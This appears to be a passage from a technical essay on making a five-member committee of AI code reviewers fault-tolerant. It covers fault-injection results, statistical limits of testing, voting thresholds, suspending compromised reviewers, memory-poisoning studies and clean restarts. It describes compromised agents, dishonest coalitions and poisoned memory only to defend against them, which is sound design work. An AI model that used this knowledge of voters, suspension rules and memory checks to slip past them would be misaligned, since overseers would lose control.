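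*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies the effects of deliberately dropping, delaying, shortening or altering messages between agents, using more than 29,000 runs. Of the 15,882 runs in which a fault took effect, 80.2% failed, but some of those would have failed anyway. Among tasks that succeeded without the fault, about 97% failed with it when the team had a single route for evidence. When the team had a second route straight to the deciding agent, 37% to 62% failed, depending on the model. The second route carried a copy that the fault had not touched, so these figures show the most that a spare route can help.

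Switching to a different model rescued at most 4.5% of the failed runs, while switching to the layout with the second route rescued 19% to 27%. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) likewise found that when tools failed, the larger of two models kept no larger share of its normal score than the smaller one. Both studies compared only a few models, but they suggest that a company should fix its error handling before it pays for a bigger model.

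The most dangerous faults in these studies were often the hardest to notice. Zhou and colleagues found that when a message arrived incomplete but still readable, 76.2% of the resulting failures gave no immediate sign. When the final handover of evidence never arrived, every failure was immediately visible. With AgentChaos, attempts to diagnose a shortened reply found the right cause only 4.3% of the time. The company should therefore test its committee both with outages and with evidence that looks valid but lacks one required item.

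### What a clean test record can show

If a system fails on each trial with probability p, independently, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n trials is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A committee with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. If it completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the test therefore shows with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 1 in 1,000. For n trials without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n. If the committee fails once, it takes about 4,700 trials to support the same claim.

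The trials must differ from one another. A hundred small variations on each of 30 flaws make 3,000 runs, but if the variations on a flaw all pass or fail together, the runs count as only 30 trials and support a bound of about 1 in 10. If the company alters a prompt after a failure, it must restart the count of trials.

For a company that receives 200 bad changes a year, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means one bad release every five years on average. That rate may be good enough for a help page, but it is far too high for an aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculate that the expected wait for a single failure is 1.14 million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies.

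A designer also can't test the modules separately and then calculate the reliability of the whole system. Suppose three versions of a program run once a second, each fails once in a million runs, and a majority decides. Butler and Finelli put the chance of a system failure in one hour at about one in 100 million if the versions fail independently, but the chance could be as high as one in 200 if they tend to fail together.

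Showing that modules fail independently takes just as long. In another of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and a shared failure occurs once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably reveal no shared failure, so the versions would seem independent, but the system would fail over 300 times as often as it would if they were.

Systems that make few decisions are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing it to even the one-in-a-billion target takes only 16 days. A review committee also makes few decisions, but each takes minutes, and someone has to know the right answer. Three thousand reviews of five minutes each take 250 hours of running time, which the company can spread over many machines, but finding 3,000 different bad changes is much harder.

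### What the design has to prove

No number of random trials can establish the limits of what an intelligent attacker will do, so the company needs to show from the design, as well as by testing, that containment holds. It can show from its settings that no reviewer's login may write to anything another reviewer reads. It can also check the voter on all 243 combinations of ballots and verify the quorum rules by arithmetic. These arguments cover faults that nobody thought to inject, as long as the machines enforce the settings correctly.

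Lala and Harper say that engineers have to validate safety-critical computers mainly with models, simulations and proofs, using test data as support. When engineers at their own laboratory wrote a mathematical description of one part of a parallel computer, for example, they found a gap in the specification that would have stopped every redundant channel at once. The inputs that triggered it were too unusual for normal tests to include, but they could realistically occur in use.

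The company can measure the reviewers' judgement but cannot prove it sound, and Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". If the committee's votes are the only safeguard, the company cannot claim a lower rate of bad releases than it has measured, even if it has proved that the isolation works.

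### When to suspend a module

Some behaviour justifies suspending a reviewer immediately, such as signing two different votes on one change or trying to use another reviewer's login. A reviewer that is working properly should do neither, and a program can detect both without judging whether the change is good.

Losing votes is weaker evidence of a fault. deVadoss and Artzt would flag or restart a module that departs from the consensus "too often", but give no limit. Suppose five sound reviewers each independently err on 10% of changes. The majority then outvotes each of them on almost 10% of changes. If the company suspends any reviewer that loses at least five votes in a block of 20, it will suspend a sound one about once every 100 changes. Raising the limit to eight reduces this to about once every 10,000 changes.

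The higher limit also lets real faults through. If a quarter of all changes are bad, a reviewer that approves everything loses only about five votes in 20. A compromised reviewer that waits for one particular change may not lose an unusual number of votes before that change arrives. Lost votes are therefore a reason to investigate, and the company should compare them with the reviewer's record in testing.

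Every suspension reduces the number of further faults the system can survive. Four modules that exchange votes without a trusted voter can survive one Byzantine fault. After the company removes the faulty module, the remaining three can carry on but cannot survive another such fault. If each module fails independently, once in 100 days on average, the chance that one of the three fails is 26% during a ten-day repair and about 0.1% during a one-hour replacement. The company should therefore keep a tested spare ready.

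With a trusted voter, the five-member committee can lose a reviewer and still tolerate one fault. The result then depends on whether the company suspended the compromised reviewer and whether it keeps the threshold at three. The table assumes that each sound reviewer errs independently 10% of the time in either direction, and that the compromised one always votes for the wrong outcome.

| Situation | Bad changes released | Good changes blocked |
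|---|---|---|
| All five voting, three approvals needed | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Compromised reviewer suspended, three needed | 0.4% | 5.2% |
| Sound reviewer suspended by mistake, three needed | 2.8% | 27% |
| Sound reviewer suspended by mistake, two needed | 27% | 2.8% |

Suspending the wrong reviewer makes the committee block far more good changes, and a manager may want to lower the threshold so that work can continue. Lowering it would let more than a quarter of bad changes through. The company should keep the threshold at three and have people review the blocked changes.

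*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that classical Byzantine guarantees do not apply to networks of these agents, partly because the number of compromised agents can grow while the system runs. That claim is too strong for a committee with working containment, because the guarantees hold as long as no more than f reviewers are faulty. But the possibility of such growth is a good reason to stop automatic releases if a second reviewer shows signs of compromise before the company has replaced the first.

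### Restarting without reinfection

The company should save a suspended reviewer's logs and notes before restarting it, since they may show what went wrong. It can then repeat the failed review in a fresh workspace. Lala and Harper use this idea for computers. The same software will succeed on the same input if a passing disturbance caused the failure, but if the software caused it, the system needs a different version or input. A reviewer's output varies, so the company should repeat the review several times. If the reviewer keeps failing, restarting the same model will not help.

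deVadoss and Artzt suggest that the other modules supply a restarted one with the current state of the task. They add that a module whose decisions are independent of one another can simply start fresh, and the review committee should do that. The company reloads the model, instructions and tools from a signed copy that no reviewer can change, and issues a new login in case an attacker has the old one.

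Agents that need long-term memory are harder to clean. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a supplier's document with a payment instruction that is valid only until 30 June. An agent stores the instruction without the date, and in July it sends a payment to an obsolete account. Restarting the agent would not help if it reloaded the same memory.

Chen and colleagues tested 310 such cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. The harmful content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases. They then asked the agents to repair their memory. The agents removed or neutralised the harmful content and kept everything they were supposed to keep in only 56.1% of the poisoned cases, so asking an agent to repair its own memory is a poor way to restore it. This result varied by up to 41 points between set-ups that differed only in their memory system.

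Memory from other agents may be no safer. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes how one agent can store a poisoned input in shared memory, where it has no effect until another agent retrieves it, perhaps weeks later. Comparing copies gives some protection. If at most f agents are faulty and f + 1 agents supply the same state, at least one of those agents is sound. However, sound agents may all have stored the same false rule if they read the same poisoned document. It is safer to rebuild the memory from original records and have a person approve any standing instructions.

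After the restart, the voter should record the reviewer's votes without counting them. The company can restore the reviewer's vote once the reviewer's error rates on the test changes return to their earlier level.

### When the outvoted module was right

Suspending a module does the most harm when it is the only one that detects a danger, like the module that reports a person in the plastic-bag example or the agent with the decisive fact in Anthropic's hidden-profile experiment.

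Suppose four reviewers run on one model and a fifth runs on another. One change in ten is bad. The four unanimously approve 3% of the bad changes and 90% of the good ones. The fifth judges 90% of changes correctly, regardless of how the others vote. When it is the only reviewer to refuse a change, it will be right about one time in thirty. A rule that only counts lost votes would count all thirty refusals against the fifth reviewer, including the one that could have stopped a bad release.

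The company should record every dissent with its evidence, and a person should review those dissents before removing a reviewer for losing votes. The person can run any test that the reviewer supplied and check whether the company later had to reverse the change. The person then marks each dissent as right, wrong or undecided, and only the wrong ones count towards removal. The other reviewers should have no say in removals, since a dishonest coalition could use them to gain a majority.

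When a reviewer clearly breaks the rules, the company suspends it first to limit the damage, then reviews its dissents before making the removal permanent. If the suspended reviewer was the only one to reject a change, that change should wait for a person to review it, because a compromised reviewer can still be right about a security hole.

### What the EU AI Act and ISO 26262 ask for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers may achieve this through technical redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, but the article does not specify a number of modules or a voting rule. It also requires protection against attempts to manipulate a system through its training data or inputs, which five copies of the same vulnerable model would not provide.

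These duties do not apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a new regulation has moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and that other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The high-risk categories include tools for selecting job applicants. A committee that reviews ordinary company software would not normally count as high-risk.

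The car standard ISO 26262 lets designers split a strict safety requirement between two redundant elements and develop each to a lower level, but only with evidence that the elements are sufficiently independent. Designers have to analyse failures with a common cause as well as show freedom from interference. Under the standard, duplicating the same hardware or software does not in general justify the lower level.

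As part of this evidence, a builder can use the containment test results to address failures that spread, and the measurements of how often modules are wrong together to address common causes. Neither replaces the design analysis that the standard requires.

### Acceptance checklist for the review committee

AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends written acceptance criteria for each failure scenario and fault injection at least once a month. For the five-reviewer committee with a trusted voter, the criteria could be:

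- **Containment:** With each reviewer in turn under a tester's control, no planted string reaches another reviewer, and no other reviewer's files, notes or login change.
- **Resources:** A reviewer that uses everything it can get does not make another miss the deadline.
- **Counting:** The voter gives the right result for all 243 combinations of ballots, and rejects duplicate, altered and late ones.
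- **Evidence:** A program rejects any package that is out of date or lacks a required item.
- **Masking:** With each reviewer in turn voting for the wrong outcome, the shares of bad changes released and good changes blocked stay within limits the company set before the test. The test includes enough different changes to support those limits.
- **Suspension:** The threshold stays at three when a reviewer is missing, and releases stop if fewer than three are available.
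- **Restart:** The replacement loads only signed files, receives no notes from other reviewers, and is ready within the agreed time.
- **Dissent:** A named person has reviewed a reviewer's dissents before its permanent removal.
- **Repetition:** The company repeats the tests every month, and whenever a model, prompt, tool or permission changes.
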